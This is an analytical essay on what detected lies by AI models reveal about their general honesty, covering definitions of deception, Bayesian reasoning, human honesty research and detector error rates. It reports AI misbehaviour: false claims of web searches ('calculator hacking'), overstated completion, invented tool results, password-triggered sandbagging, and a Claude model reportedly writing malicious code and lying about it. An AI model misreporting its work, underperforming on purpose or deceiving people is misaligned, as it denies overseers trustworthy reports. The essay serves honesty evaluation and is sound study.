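# What a Few Detected Deceptions Show About an AI System's General Honesty

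## What counts as a deception, and what a disposition is

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and generate text in reply to prompts. Companies sell them as assistants that answer questions, write code and operate other software. These assistants sometimes state falsehoods despite having the correct information. Many known cases are trivial, such as an assistant reporting that it ran a check when it didn't. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators want to know how much such a case reveals about the same system's honesty in other work, especially where a falsehood could do serious harm. The answer depends partly on what kind of act the case involves and partly on what it means for a program to have a tendency to be dishonest.

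One well-documented case comes from ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, describes a habit that appeared with GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web search tool to do a calculation and then behaved towards the user as if it had searched the web. The researchers named the habit "calculator hacking" and class it as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose the model's reply reads "I searched the web, and the total is 4,310." The total may well be right, but the claim about the search is false.

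### Error, falsehood, lie and deception

When a model makes a statement, three things can differ: what is true (T), what the model believes (B), and what it states (S). *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by comparing them, and most of the terms in this section are based on the same comparisons.

- A falsehood is a false statement, whatever its cause: S differs from T. An investigator needs only to know the truth. In the example the log of tool calls supplies it, because the log contains a sum and no search.
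- An error is a falsehood that the model holds true: S agrees with B, and B differs from T. A model that misread its own log and took the sum for a search would have made an error.
- A lie is a statement that contradicts what the model demonstrably holds true: S differs from B. Here the investigator needs some sign of B.
- A deception is any act, silence and concealment included, that tends to give someone a false belief and serves some aim by doing so. It calls for a sign of the aim, and it need not contain a false sentence.

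These definitions separate honesty from accuracy. A system can lie often despite being well informed, or make many errors out of ignorance without lying. A lie can even be true if the belief it contradicts is mistaken, as *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The sign of what a model holds true causes the most trouble, since nobody can simply look a belief up. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a pragmatic line from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief helps to predict what the system does. Hollinsworth and colleagues turn a similar idea into a working rule. Let C be everything that comes before the reply. The reply contains a "knowing falsehood" if it asserts some statement s while Bel(¬s | C) holds, that is, while the model, given C, believes s to be false. They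 accept any of three grounds for ascribing a belief:

- The context contains clear evidence, such as a tool result that states the fact.
- Neutral questioning brings the belief out. The model denies the fact under some pressure or incentive, and states it with high probability once the experimenter removes the pressure and changes as little else as possible.
- Training put the belief there. The model performs well on a body of training text that it could not have mastered without absorbing the fact.

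The search example rests on contextual evidence, because the sum appears in the conversation before the claim. This kind of evidence is the easiest to apply, though it assumes the model is competent enough to take in what its context plainly contains. In other cases, the transcript alone can't show whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models, one of which experimenters had trained to have a certain hidden goal. Both denied having the goal in transcripts of the same form, but only the model trained to have it was lying.

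A model that contradicts itself has not necessarily lied. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* that a model may hold different beliefs in different contexts, with neither of them the "real" one. One of their test cases shows how hard it can be to identify a lie. They trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Its wrong answers without the password might be lies, but the model might also believe them or have no settled belief about them. To test this, the researchers had the model write the user's next message. This simulated user said the solution was wrong in 77% of the cases where it was wrong and in 40% of the cases where it was right. The gap suggests that the model partly recognized its own mistakes, though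 the researchers call their evidence significant but not definitive.

Researchers also draw the boundary in different places. Wang and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model generally knows better, even if it is momentarily confused or the user asked for a wrong answer. They want the term to cover exactly those falsehoods that someone could in principle detect with access to the model alone. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) serve another purpose and exclude confusion, miscalculation, contradictions that a typing slip could explain, and deceptive plans that appear in the model's reasoning but not in its answer. Two teams could therefore count quite different numbers of deceptions in the same transcripts without either making a mistake.

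Definitions of deception differ over whether it requires intention. On the standard philosophical view described in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief, while lying means asserting something false. A footballer's feint can therefore deceive without asserting anything. Writing fiction isn't lying, even though fiction contains falsehoods. Older definitions of deception required only that someone cause a false belief, but critics cited in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) objected that this includes accidents. Research on language models is similarly divided. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires both a deceptive intention and deceptive behaviour, while *The Secret Agenda* (2025) makes no assumption about beliefs and defines deception by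 observable conduct that could mislead. A purely behavioural definition is easy to apply but includes honest mistakes, whereas intention is hard to establish in a program.

Requiring an aim is a compromise. The false impression only has to benefit the system in some way, such as by earning it a better score, and the system need not have consciously planned it. The best evidence of an aim is often the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. When Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, withheld this text from the model that graded the replies, their estimates of most kinds of misconduct got only somewhat worse, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

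The search claim is certainly false, and it is a lie if we make the reasonable assumption that the model registers its own tool calls. We can't tell from the tool log whether it is also a deception. Training may have rewarded replies that looked well researched, in which case the false impression had a use, or it may have rewarded simply calling the tool, in which case the false impression was a by-product.

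### The common trivial falsehoods

Calculator hacking belongs to a family of small misstatements that Williams and colleagues track in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, all of them rare (none exceeded about three replies per thousand for GPT-5.4, a later model). The main ones are these:

- claimed real-world experiences, where the assistant writes of places it has visited, things it owns or people it knows;
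- overstated completion, where it reports a task as finished, or a question as answered, when neither is so;
- invented or misreported tool results;
- hidden uncertainty, where it presents a guess or a partial finding as settled;
- imaginary background work, where it tells the user that it is still working on something after it has stopped;
- fabricated facts, where it presents something as true after its own chain of thought has indicated otherwise.

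These cases do not all get the same label. A fabricated fact in this sense is a lie by definition, because the chain of thought provides evidence of what the model believes. Hidden uncertainty may involve only a missing "probably" and no false sentence, so if it is misconduct, it is deception without a lie. *Confidently Deceptive* counts such withholding only where the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a false impression. Overstated completion could be any of the four. A model that stops halfway through a list and says it has finished may have lost its place, and a person who has only the final message cannot tell whether it did.

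### Dispositions

A falsehood is a single event. A disposition, which evaluators usually call a propensity, is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A model can have a disposition to misreport failed tests even in a week when no tests fail, just as glass is fragile while it sits safely on a shelf.

A disposition is different from a capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do, its capability, from what it tends to do, its propensity. A model that could write a flawless false report may never write one. A capable system can also fail because of a tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that can assign staff to tasks optimally but does it badly because of an age or gender bias. The European Union's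 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk, according to a summary by the law firm BCLP.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the difference a mathematical form. For a capability of level θ and a task of difficulty b, the usual model makes the probability of success σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. More capability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

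σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

and rescale the result, so that success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Hidden uncertainty fits this picture rather well. One of the dimensions they measure runs from pronouncing on matters the system does not know to declining to answer, and a useful assistant has to avoid both ends. Outright lying fits less well, since few tasks call for a moderate amount of it. In that case one of the limits drops out and the formula returns to the ordinary one-sided curve.

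A description of a disposition needs to cover how often the behaviour occurs, under what conditions, and how bad its results are. Frequency means little without the conditions, because the overall rate is the sum of w(c) × p(c) over all situations, where p(c) is the probability of the behaviour in situation c and w(c) is the share of conversations in which that situation arises. Suppose a model misreports its work in 10% of coding tasks where a tool has failed, and in 0.01% of everything else. The same model will have a rate of about 5% on a test set where half the items are such coding tasks, and about 0.11% in a product where they make up 1% of the traffic. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise many current evaluations for reducing a tendency to one average that shifts with the mixture of situations in the test.

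The consequences of the behaviour vary even more widely. A user who wrongly believes that an assistant searched the web usually loses very little. At the other extreme, Semafor reported in August 2026 that a Claude model in a British government test wrote malicious code, used fake accounts to press a developer to adopt it, and then lied to people about it.

### What has the disposition

"The AI lied" leaves open what did the lying. There are at least three candidates, and they support different predictions.

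The tendency to deceive may belong to the trained model, the set of numerical weights that training produces. If so, it should carry over to every product built on the model, though particular instructions may mask it.

Another is the assistant character. A language model can write many voices, and the helpful assistant is one part it has learned to play. Wang and colleagues used this idea in one of their prompts, which casts the model as an author explaining how he writes the assistant's lines. On this view, the character may deny something the author believes, much as an honest novelist can write a liar. The character can also change. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* says that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If the assistant has slipped into another role, a falsehood it tells there is weak evidence about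 its usual character.

The last candidate is the deployed product, meaning the model together with its standing instructions, tools and safety filters. Calculator hacking could not occur in a product without a browser tool. Sheahan and Carroll note that the rates they report describe OpenAI's whole production set-up, not the model in isolation. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one deployment than between one model and its successor. They add that OpenAI was updating the standing instructions over the same period, which makes the cause hard to isolate. Still, the finding is evidence against treating a product's rate as a fixed trait of the model's weights.

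Someone who learns that an AI system was caught in a falsehood has three questions to settle. The first is whether the falsehood reflects a general tendency, so that a false claim about a web search makes a false claim about a safety test more likely, or a narrow habit tied to one tool. The second is whether the count is right, since a detector misses some lies and flags some honest replies. The third is how to combine frequency with severity when the common falsehoods are mostly harmless and the harmful ones are rare.

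## What a single detected lie is evidence for

Suppose an auditor catches a model claiming a web search that it never made. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how to weigh a general disposition to lie against a narrow habit of misreporting tool use. Call the general disposition G, the narrow habit N and the evidence E. Then

P(G | E) / P(N | E) = [P(G) / P(N)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | N)].

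The ratio P(G) / P(N) gives the odds of a general disposition (G) against a narrow habit (N) before the auditor saw any evidence. The likelihood ratio, P(E | G) / P(E | N), measures how far the evidence (E) should move those odds. A lie favours the general disposition only to the extent that it is more likely under G than under N. If it is equally likely under both, an auditor who is certain that the model lied still learns nothing about which explanation is right.

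### A worked example

Suppose one hypothesis is that a model lies in 5% of its replies in every kind of task, and another is that it lies in 5% of its reports on tool use and never anywhere else. An auditor reads 200 reports on tool use and finds ten lies. The expected number is ten under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. Finding more lies in tool-use reports at the same rate would make the auditor surer of the 5% figure, but no surer that the model lies in other tasks.

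Replies of another kind do distinguish G from N. Suppose the auditor reads 60 document summaries and finds no lies. This result is certain under N but has a probability of only 0.95^60, or 0.046, under G, so it favours N by about 22 to 1. Someone who initially thought G three times as likely as N should now think N about seven times as likely as G. A single detected lie among the summaries would have ruled out N, provided that the detector never flags an honest reply.

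The result depends heavily on what share of lies the detector catches. If it catches only half, then under G the auditor would expect to detect a lie in 2.5% of the summaries, and the probability of 60 clean summaries is 0.975^60, or about 0.22. The same audit then favours N by only about 4.6 to 1, and the auditor would need about 122 clean summaries to get back to 22 to 1.

G and N are also extremes. A model might lie in 5% of its reports on tool use and 0.5% of everything else. All sixty summaries would then be clean 74% of the time, so finding them clean is hardly any evidence against this weaker general tendency. The audit would need a little over 600 clean replies to exclude it as firmly as it excluded G. Even one lie in 200 could be far too many in some settings, such as reports on safety tests.

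The example also assumes that everyone knew in advance which kind of task the habit would affect. Suppose instead that there are ten equally common kinds, that a narrow habit could affect any one of them, and that the auditor draws one reply at random and finds a lie. The chance of this was 5% under G but only 0.5% under N, because under N the model never lies in nine of the ten kinds. The lie therefore favours G by 10 to 1. This advantage disappears if the narrow habit makes the model lie in half of its replies to one kind of task, because it then lies as often overall as it would under G. A lie found in a random draw can thus be evidence of a broad tendency, but one found where people were already looking for lies usually is not.

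### Honesty tests on schoolchildren

Bayes' theorem does not supply the starting odds. Psychologists have studied whether human dishonesty is general or narrow by testing the same people in many situations. The best-known attempt is the Character Education Inquiry, which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May directed at Teachers College, Columbia University, in the 1920s. They published its first volume, *Studies in Deceit*, in 1928. Fairchild (2006), a doctoral dissertation on character education, describes the design in detail. The main studies of deceit covered 10,865 pupils, who each spent about four hours on the tests.

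The researchers put each child in a situation where deceit was possible and recorded what the child did. In one test, pupils answered 120 vocabulary questions. The researchers secretly recorded their answers, then returned the papers with an answer key and had the pupils mark their own work. They could detect any changed answer by checking it against the record. In another test, children had to solve a block puzzle with their eyes closed. The chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeking was 1 in 4,096. To test for stealing, the researchers left a dime in each child's box of puzzles and numbered the boxes by seat. To test for lying, they asked the children whether they had cheated. They also asked questions about approved and disapproved conduct that invited flattering answers.

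The full set of tests contained 22 opportunities to cheat in classwork, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework, along with three opportunities to steal. The correlations between tests were weak. Knowing that a child had cheated in one setting helped only a little in predicting what the same child would do in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a unified trait. Their "doctrine of specificity" held that a child's conduct depends on the situation, on what the child has learned in similar situations, and on how well the child understands what the conduct implies.

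Fairchild records that they claimed to have measured deception only in the types of situation they had studied, not in general. Some of their other findings are also hard to reconcile with the doctrine. Deceit ran in families about as strongly as eye colour, and more intelligent children tended to be more honest. These patterns would be surprising if the children carried nothing from one situation to the next.

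The philosopher John Doris sides with specificity in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character* (2002). He calls a trait stable if it shows itself repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent if it shows itself across widely different ones, including some that do little to encourage it. Doris accepts stability but rejects consistency. He thinks people have "local" traits, so someone may be reliably helpful in one situation and reliably unhelpful in another that looks much the same. N describes a local trait, and a run of lies about web searches establishes only stability.

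### Epstein's reply and the arithmetic of averaging

Defenders of general traits answered that the critics had been comparing single acts. Any one act depends on mood, luck, and circumstances, so two single acts will correlate weakly even if a real trait influences both. Seymour Epstein made this case in 1979 with data from several areas of behaviour. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, summarise his finding that reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions. They add that people whose single responses look inconsistent may show highly stable patterns when those responses are averaged.

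The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose k tests have an average correlation of r with one another, and put every test on a scale where its variance is 1. The variance of the total score is then k + k(k − 1)r. If a second set of k similar tests has the same correlations, the covariance between the two totals is k²r. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the totals, which is the reliability R:

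R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r = 0.2, a weak correlation of the kind Hartshorne and May found, then R is 0.2 for one test, 0.56 for five, and 0.83 (4/4.8) for 20. As tests are added, what they have in common accumulates in the total, while the accidents of each test tend to cancel. A researcher with 20 tests per child could therefore rank the children by honesty fairly well, even though any two of the tests correlate only weakly.

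This still does not justify generalizing from a single lie. With a correlation of 0.2 between tests, one test accounts for only 4% of the variation in another. One test better predicts a child's average over a very large number of such tests, with a correlation of √0.2, or about 0.45, but that still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Epstein and the critics can both be right, because the critics were asking about one occasion and Epstein about the average of many.

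Averaging over 20 occasions in one situation gives a reliable figure for that situation, but only tests from many situations can reveal a trait that spans them. Diener and Larsen therefore treat stability over time and consistency across situations as separate quantities, and researchers can measure either one with single acts or with averages. An evaluator who has collected 20 false claims about web searches has averaged over occasions but sampled only one situation.

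### Why one dishonest act outweighs one honest act

People tend to draw a stronger conclusion from one dishonest act than from one honest one. The social psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer argued in 1979 that people expect an honest person to behave honestly nearly all the time, but think a dishonest person may behave either way. In the 1980s John Skowronski and Donal Carlston developed this into an account of how well an act separates one type of person from another. On their account, bad acts are more informative than good ones about morality, but good performances are more informative than bad ones about ability, because a brilliant chess player can play badly but a poor one can't play a brilliant game.

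Giving one lie more weight than one true statement is sound Bayesian reasoning if the expectations about how often honest and dishonest speakers lie are right. Suppose an honest speaker lies once in 1,000 statements and a dishonest one once in 20. A lie then favours "dishonest" by 50 to 1, while a true statement favours "honest" by only 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1, so it takes about 78 true statements to offset one lie. Doris similarly suggests that a person who falters only now and then may count as a coward, though he thinks most traits require more regular evidence.

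This reasoning assumes that honest speakers almost never lie and that the observer has seen only a few statements. Both assumptions fail for a language model. A widely used assistant may produce millions of replies, and if it lies in one of every 10,000, a million replies will contain about 100 lies. With that many replies, at least one lie is nearly certain under any realistic hypothesis about the model, so finding one is not surprising. How often the model lies, and in what kinds of task, can still distinguish these hypotheses.

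The other problem is that the 50 to 1 ratio compares a dishonest speaker with an honest one, not a general disposition to lie with a narrow habit of lying. A lie can be strong evidence that a model is not perfectly honest without indicating where else it lies.

### "False in one thing, false in everything"

Courts dealt with this inference long before psychologists did. The Latin maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything". Applied strictly, it requires a jury to reject all the testimony of a witness who lied about any part of it. Several American courts in the nineteenth century refused to apply it that strictly, for reasons that are still fairly convincing.

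In *Parsons v. Huff* (1856), the highest court of Maine observed that "the same witness may be trustworthy at one time, untrustworthy at another", and truthful about one fact but not about another. The court objected that a fixed rule sets how far to trust testimony before anyone has heard it, and without the facts needed for a sound decision. It left the jury to weigh the testimony. In *Commonwealth v. Billings* (1867), a Massachusetts court likewise held that the law does not require jurors to disregard a witness's uncorroborated testimony, even when they find that the witness deliberately swore falsely about something material to the case.

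In *State v. Moses Smith*, a murder case, a North Carolina court distinguished a witness's credibility from competency, which is whether the jury may hear the testimony at all. A false oath on one matter affects the witness's credibility on other matters, but not competency. In Bayesian terms, the lie changes the odds that the other testimony is true but does not settle whether it is. The Supreme Court of Alabama added in *Childs v. State* that a false statement made by mistake does not justify disregarding the rest of a witness's testimony.

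A proven lie is still relevant under all of these rulings, but they reject the automatic step from one lie to total distrust. The rule they reject was already narrow in *Billings*, where it covered only deliberate falsehoods about material matters. If a model falsely claims to have searched the web but gives a correct answer, the false claim would often be immaterial, and it would also not be deliberate if the model had misread its own log.

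### What carries over to a language model

Evidence from humans is a doubtful source of starting odds for an AI model, which differs from a child or a witness in several ways that affect the inference.

An evaluator can restore a model to its exact state just before a lie and generate the reply again a thousand times, which is impossible with a child who has pocketed a dime. The share of replies that contain a lie gives an estimate of the probability of lying in that situation. The evaluator can then change one detail, such as the tool or the wording of the request, and measure again. These reruns remove much of the noise that Epstein was trying to average away. Rerunning a single prompt measures very well how stable the model's behavior is in that situation, but it doesn't measure how consistent the behavior is across different situations.

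A lie by one copy of a model is also evidence about every other copy that runs with the same weights, instructions and tools, because the copies share the same tendencies. This makes detecting a lie more important in practice, since the same habit may be affecting thousands of conversations at once. But if a hundred copies tell the same lie in response to the same prompt, the auditor has in effect found one habit and doesn't have a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

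Hartshorne and May's correlations describe differences between children. A correlation of 0.2 means that children who cheated more than their classmates on one test were only slightly more likely to do so on another. Evaluators need a collection of models to compute such a correlation, and can then use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how many tests it takes to rank those models. To learn whether one particular model's dishonesty is general, they do better to measure how often it is dishonest in each kind of task, as in the audit of 60 summaries.

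Motive is the hardest difference to assess. People's lies are often connected because the same wishes recur, such as the wish to avoid blame or to look good, and a person who lies to protect a reputation at school may well do so at work. A model's lies may have no such link. Training might separately reward it for calling a search tool and for ending its replies on a confident note, and each reward might leave a small dishonest habit unconnected with the other, which would favour N.

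Yet training could also give lies in different tasks a common cause. If graders reward replies that look thorough and can't check whether the work was done, the same pressure operates in coding, research, and bookkeeping. An auditor who suspects this should look next at tasks that share the suspected cause, even if their subjects are very different. The doctrine of specificity allows for this, since it holds that a child's conduct depends partly on what the child has learned in similar situations. Only experiments can show which situations count as similar for a model.

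### Are trivial lies more telling or less?

Most detected lies concern small matters, and people draw opposite conclusions from their smallness.

On one view, a trivial lie is especially strong evidence of a disposition to lie because nothing was at stake. Doris argues, about people rather than machines, that behaviour reveals a disposition when the situation did not favour it, because the situation then cannot explain it. Someone who is sociable at a party where everybody is sociable, for example, has given little evidence of being an extravert. By this standard, a lie told under threat may mostly reflect the threat, while a lie that gains nothing has to come from the liar. It also seems natural to expect that a model that lies for no reason will lie more when it has one.

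The opposing view is that a trivial lie is weaker evidence because nothing was being hidden. Serious deception requires hiding a particular fact from a particular person, and often keeping up the story afterwards. A false remark about a web search may involve neither, and could be a stock phrase that the model produces whenever it has used a browser. A careful deceiver would have reason to avoid such remarks, since they risk exposure for no benefit. Suppose a careful deceiver told trivial lies in 0.1% of replies and a careless model did so in 1%. A trivial lie would then favour carelessness by 10 to 1. The figures are invented, but they show that a trivial lie can be evidence against the more alarming hypothesis of careful deception.

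Much of the disagreement is about what "nothing at stake" means. A model's false claim about a search may do the user no harm but still have earned a reward in training. If so, the situation did favour the lie, and the lie is no longer especially revealing under Doris's principle. The argument from low stakes needs a lie that served no purpose in use and earned no reward in training. Outsiders can seldom establish this, because they rarely know what the training rewarded.

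The two views also concern different dispositions. A trivial lie is reasonable evidence that a system readily asserts things without regard to whether they are true, which could matter a good deal in routine reports that nobody checks. It is much weaker evidence that the system would conceal something important from someone looking for it.

A follow-up question can help distinguish carelessness from concealment. Hartshorne and May asked their pupils whether they had cheated, which gave those who had a chance to lie about it. An auditor can likewise ask the model whether it really searched the web. If it readily admits that it did not, the original claim looks more like carelessness. If it denies this while the log of its tool calls is in plain view, it has told a second lie to cover the first, and concealment is the more likely explanation. The auditor can ask the question many times from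 the same point in the conversation, then ask similar questions about other tools and other kinds of work.

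## How detection distorts the count

An auditor can question a model about a handful of suspicious replies, but a widely used assistant produces far more replies than anyone can read, so developers rely on automatic detectors. Some are language models that judge the transcript, and others are classifiers that analyze the internal activity of the model under test. Detector errors can make the number of flagged replies differ greatly from the number of lies.

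### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A detector's sensitivity, s, is the share of lies that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of honest replies that it flags. If θ is the true share of replies that contain a lie, the share of all replies that the detector flags is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade the output of other models.

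Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 replies contain a lie, and a detector has 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It flags 80 of the lies and about 1,000 honest replies, so only about 7% of its flags are correct. The flagged rate is 0.108%, nearly 11 times the true rate of 0.01%. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged rate, then dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, recovers the true rate: (0.00108 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001) is about 0.0001.

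The formula works here only because the example gives the exact false-positive rate. If the auditor assumes 0.1% but the real rate is 0.11%, the detector flags about 1,180 replies and the formula gives 225 lies instead of 100. If the real rate is 0.09%, the detector flags about 980 replies and the formula gives minus 25 lies. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate turns negative whenever the flagged rate is below the assumed false-positive rate. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within about 10%, the auditor would need about 100 false flags, which means running the detector on about 100,000 replies already confirmed as honest.

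Detector errors distort a count much less when the thing being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) searched for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, using a classifier with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate only to 26.5%, because the flawed add-ons it missed nearly cancelled out the sound ones it flagged. If only one add-on in 10,000 had been flawed, the same classifier would still have flagged about 5.8% of them, almost all wrongly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when the true rate is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. The small misstatements that Williams and colleagues track in ChatGPT occur in no more than about three per thousand replies,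 which is rare enough for false flags to matter.

If a detector is only slightly more likely to flag a lie than an honest reply, s − f is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every small error in the flagged rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and its margin of error can grow sharply. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* recommends estimating s and f on a random subsample of the content under study, since a convenient set of examples may be easier or harder to judge.

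When lies are rare, it's often simpler to have people read the flagged replies. In the example, someone who read all 1,080 would find the 80 real lies, and dividing 80 by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives an estimate of 100 lies in total. This method doesn't require the false-positive rate, but it still requires the sensitivity, which is harder to measure because it depends on lies that the detector never flagged.

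### How well current detectors work

Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Another common measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies left unflagged. Neither measure depends on how common lies are, so when lies are rare, a detector can score well on both even though most of the replies it flags are honest.

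In November 2025, Wang and colleagues reported on a lie detector that asks a model whether a quoted transcript of its own replies contains falsehoods. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 across five settings, and 0.88 after the model was trained further on examples of honest confession. Most of their detectors also flagged around 5% of replies to ordinary requests. The researchers think this could be close to the true rate of dishonesty, given their broad definition of a lie. But if almost all of those flags were wrong, a million such replies would produce nearly 50,000 false alarms.

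A detector that works on one kind of lie often fails on another. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models from Google's Gemma family to say whether they had lied. Training raised their AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it covered, but they reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Training on one form of feigned inability helped with another, deliberately poor chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. The researchers suspect the detectors learned the surface form of each setting rather than anything about deception. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no extra training, although only in these controlled settings.

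*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar gap between models prompted to lie and models trained to conceal something. Three detectors that did not read the chain of thought had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 0.65 on the trained liars. A language model that read the chain of thought did better, at 0.82. However, the comparison favoured it because the researchers had kept only lies where the chain of thought showed what the model believed.

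Cooney and colleagues also rechecked an earlier detector that reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. They found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the detector caught 73.2% of lies. Using 96% in the correction formula would have underestimated the number of lies by about a quarter.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on four models, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers in a data set. At best, a detector caught 47% of a model's lies. In the example of a million replies with 100 lies, a detector with those rates would flag 47 lies and about 10,000 honest replies.

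Their study also gives a reason to doubt some of the better scores. In one data set, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. For one model, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that checks only whether a reply denies knowledge achieves an AUROC of 0.916. That rule cannot distinguish a false "I do not know" from a true one, as a lie detector would need to.

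All of these figures depend on labels that mark which replies were lies, and the labels are uncertain too. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels when a second model reviewed them with fuller information. Cooney and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that testing a detector requires known lies, and establishing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection. Every lie in the test can therefore be detected in at least one way, and the measured sensitivity is probably too high for lies that can't be identified like this.

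### Easy lies are over-represented among those caught

Suppose a model tells 100 trivial lies and 100 skilled ones, and a detector catches half of the trivial lies and 2% of the skilled ones. The auditor sees 50 trivial lies and two skilled ones, so trivial lies make up 96% of the lies caught but only 50% of the lies told. In general, the ratio of trivial to skilled lies among those caught equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates, which is 25 here. An auditor would therefore expect to see almost entirely trivial lies even if skilled lies were just as common.

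The auditor could divide each count by the detection rate for that kind of lie, which gives 50/0.5 = 100 trivial lies and 2/0.02 = 100 skilled ones. But the estimate for skilled lies depends on only two detected lies. With slightly different luck, there might have been one or four, and the estimate would have been 50 or 200. It also depends on the 2% detection rate, which someone would have to measure on skilled lies already known to be lies.

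Real monitors detect some kinds of misbehaviour better than others. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested language models as monitors of other models' misbehaviour. The monitors tended to over-flag transcripts that contained explicit, quotable text related to misconduct, and they often missed flattery and bias, which seldom show in a single sentence. Monitors that missed less also tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54), so making a monitor more sensitive is likely to produce more of them.

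An investigator can catch a false claim about a web search by checking the tool log, but a misleading summary of a long report may contain no sentence that any log could disprove. The many false claims about searches in published findings are therefore weak evidence that misleading summaries are rare.

### Searching where lies are likely

People who look for lies usually choose tasks where they expect to find them, such as coding tasks in which a tool has failed. This choice can bias the count in either direction.

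A targeted search can lead people to overestimate or underestimate how often a model lies. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 conversations in which a tool failed, out of 1,000,000 in total, and finds 50 lies, while the other 990,000 contain 50 more that nobody looks for. The model's true rate is 0.01%. Someone who took the 0.5% rate in the searched conversations as the general rate would overstate the true rate by a factor of 50. Someone who assumed the unsearched conversations were free of lies would divide 50 by 1,000,000 and get 0.005%, half the true rate.

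Detection can also give a false picture of what kinds of lies a model tells. Once developers know about a habit such as calculator hacking, they can search for it, and each further case they find makes it look more typical of the model. The count leaves out habits that nobody has thought of, however common they are.

An auditor can keep the efficiency of a targeted search without the bias by giving each conversation a known chance of being selected and weighting the results by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the auditor reads one in ten of the suspicious conversations and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each lie found in the suspicious group then counts as ten, and each lie found elsewhere counts as 1,000. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* uses weights of this kind. The estimate may still be very imprecise, because a single lie found in the thinly sampled group adds 1,000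 to the total.

User complaints and public incident lists are also selected samples, and nobody knows how likely a case is to enter them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes two such lists that define an incident slightly differently, and says that people systematically underreport harms from AI.

### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no lies still puts a limit on how common they can be. If the true rate is θ, the probability that n randomly chosen replies are all clean is (1 − θ)^n. Setting this to 5% gives n × ln(1 − θ) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so

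θ ≈ 3/n.

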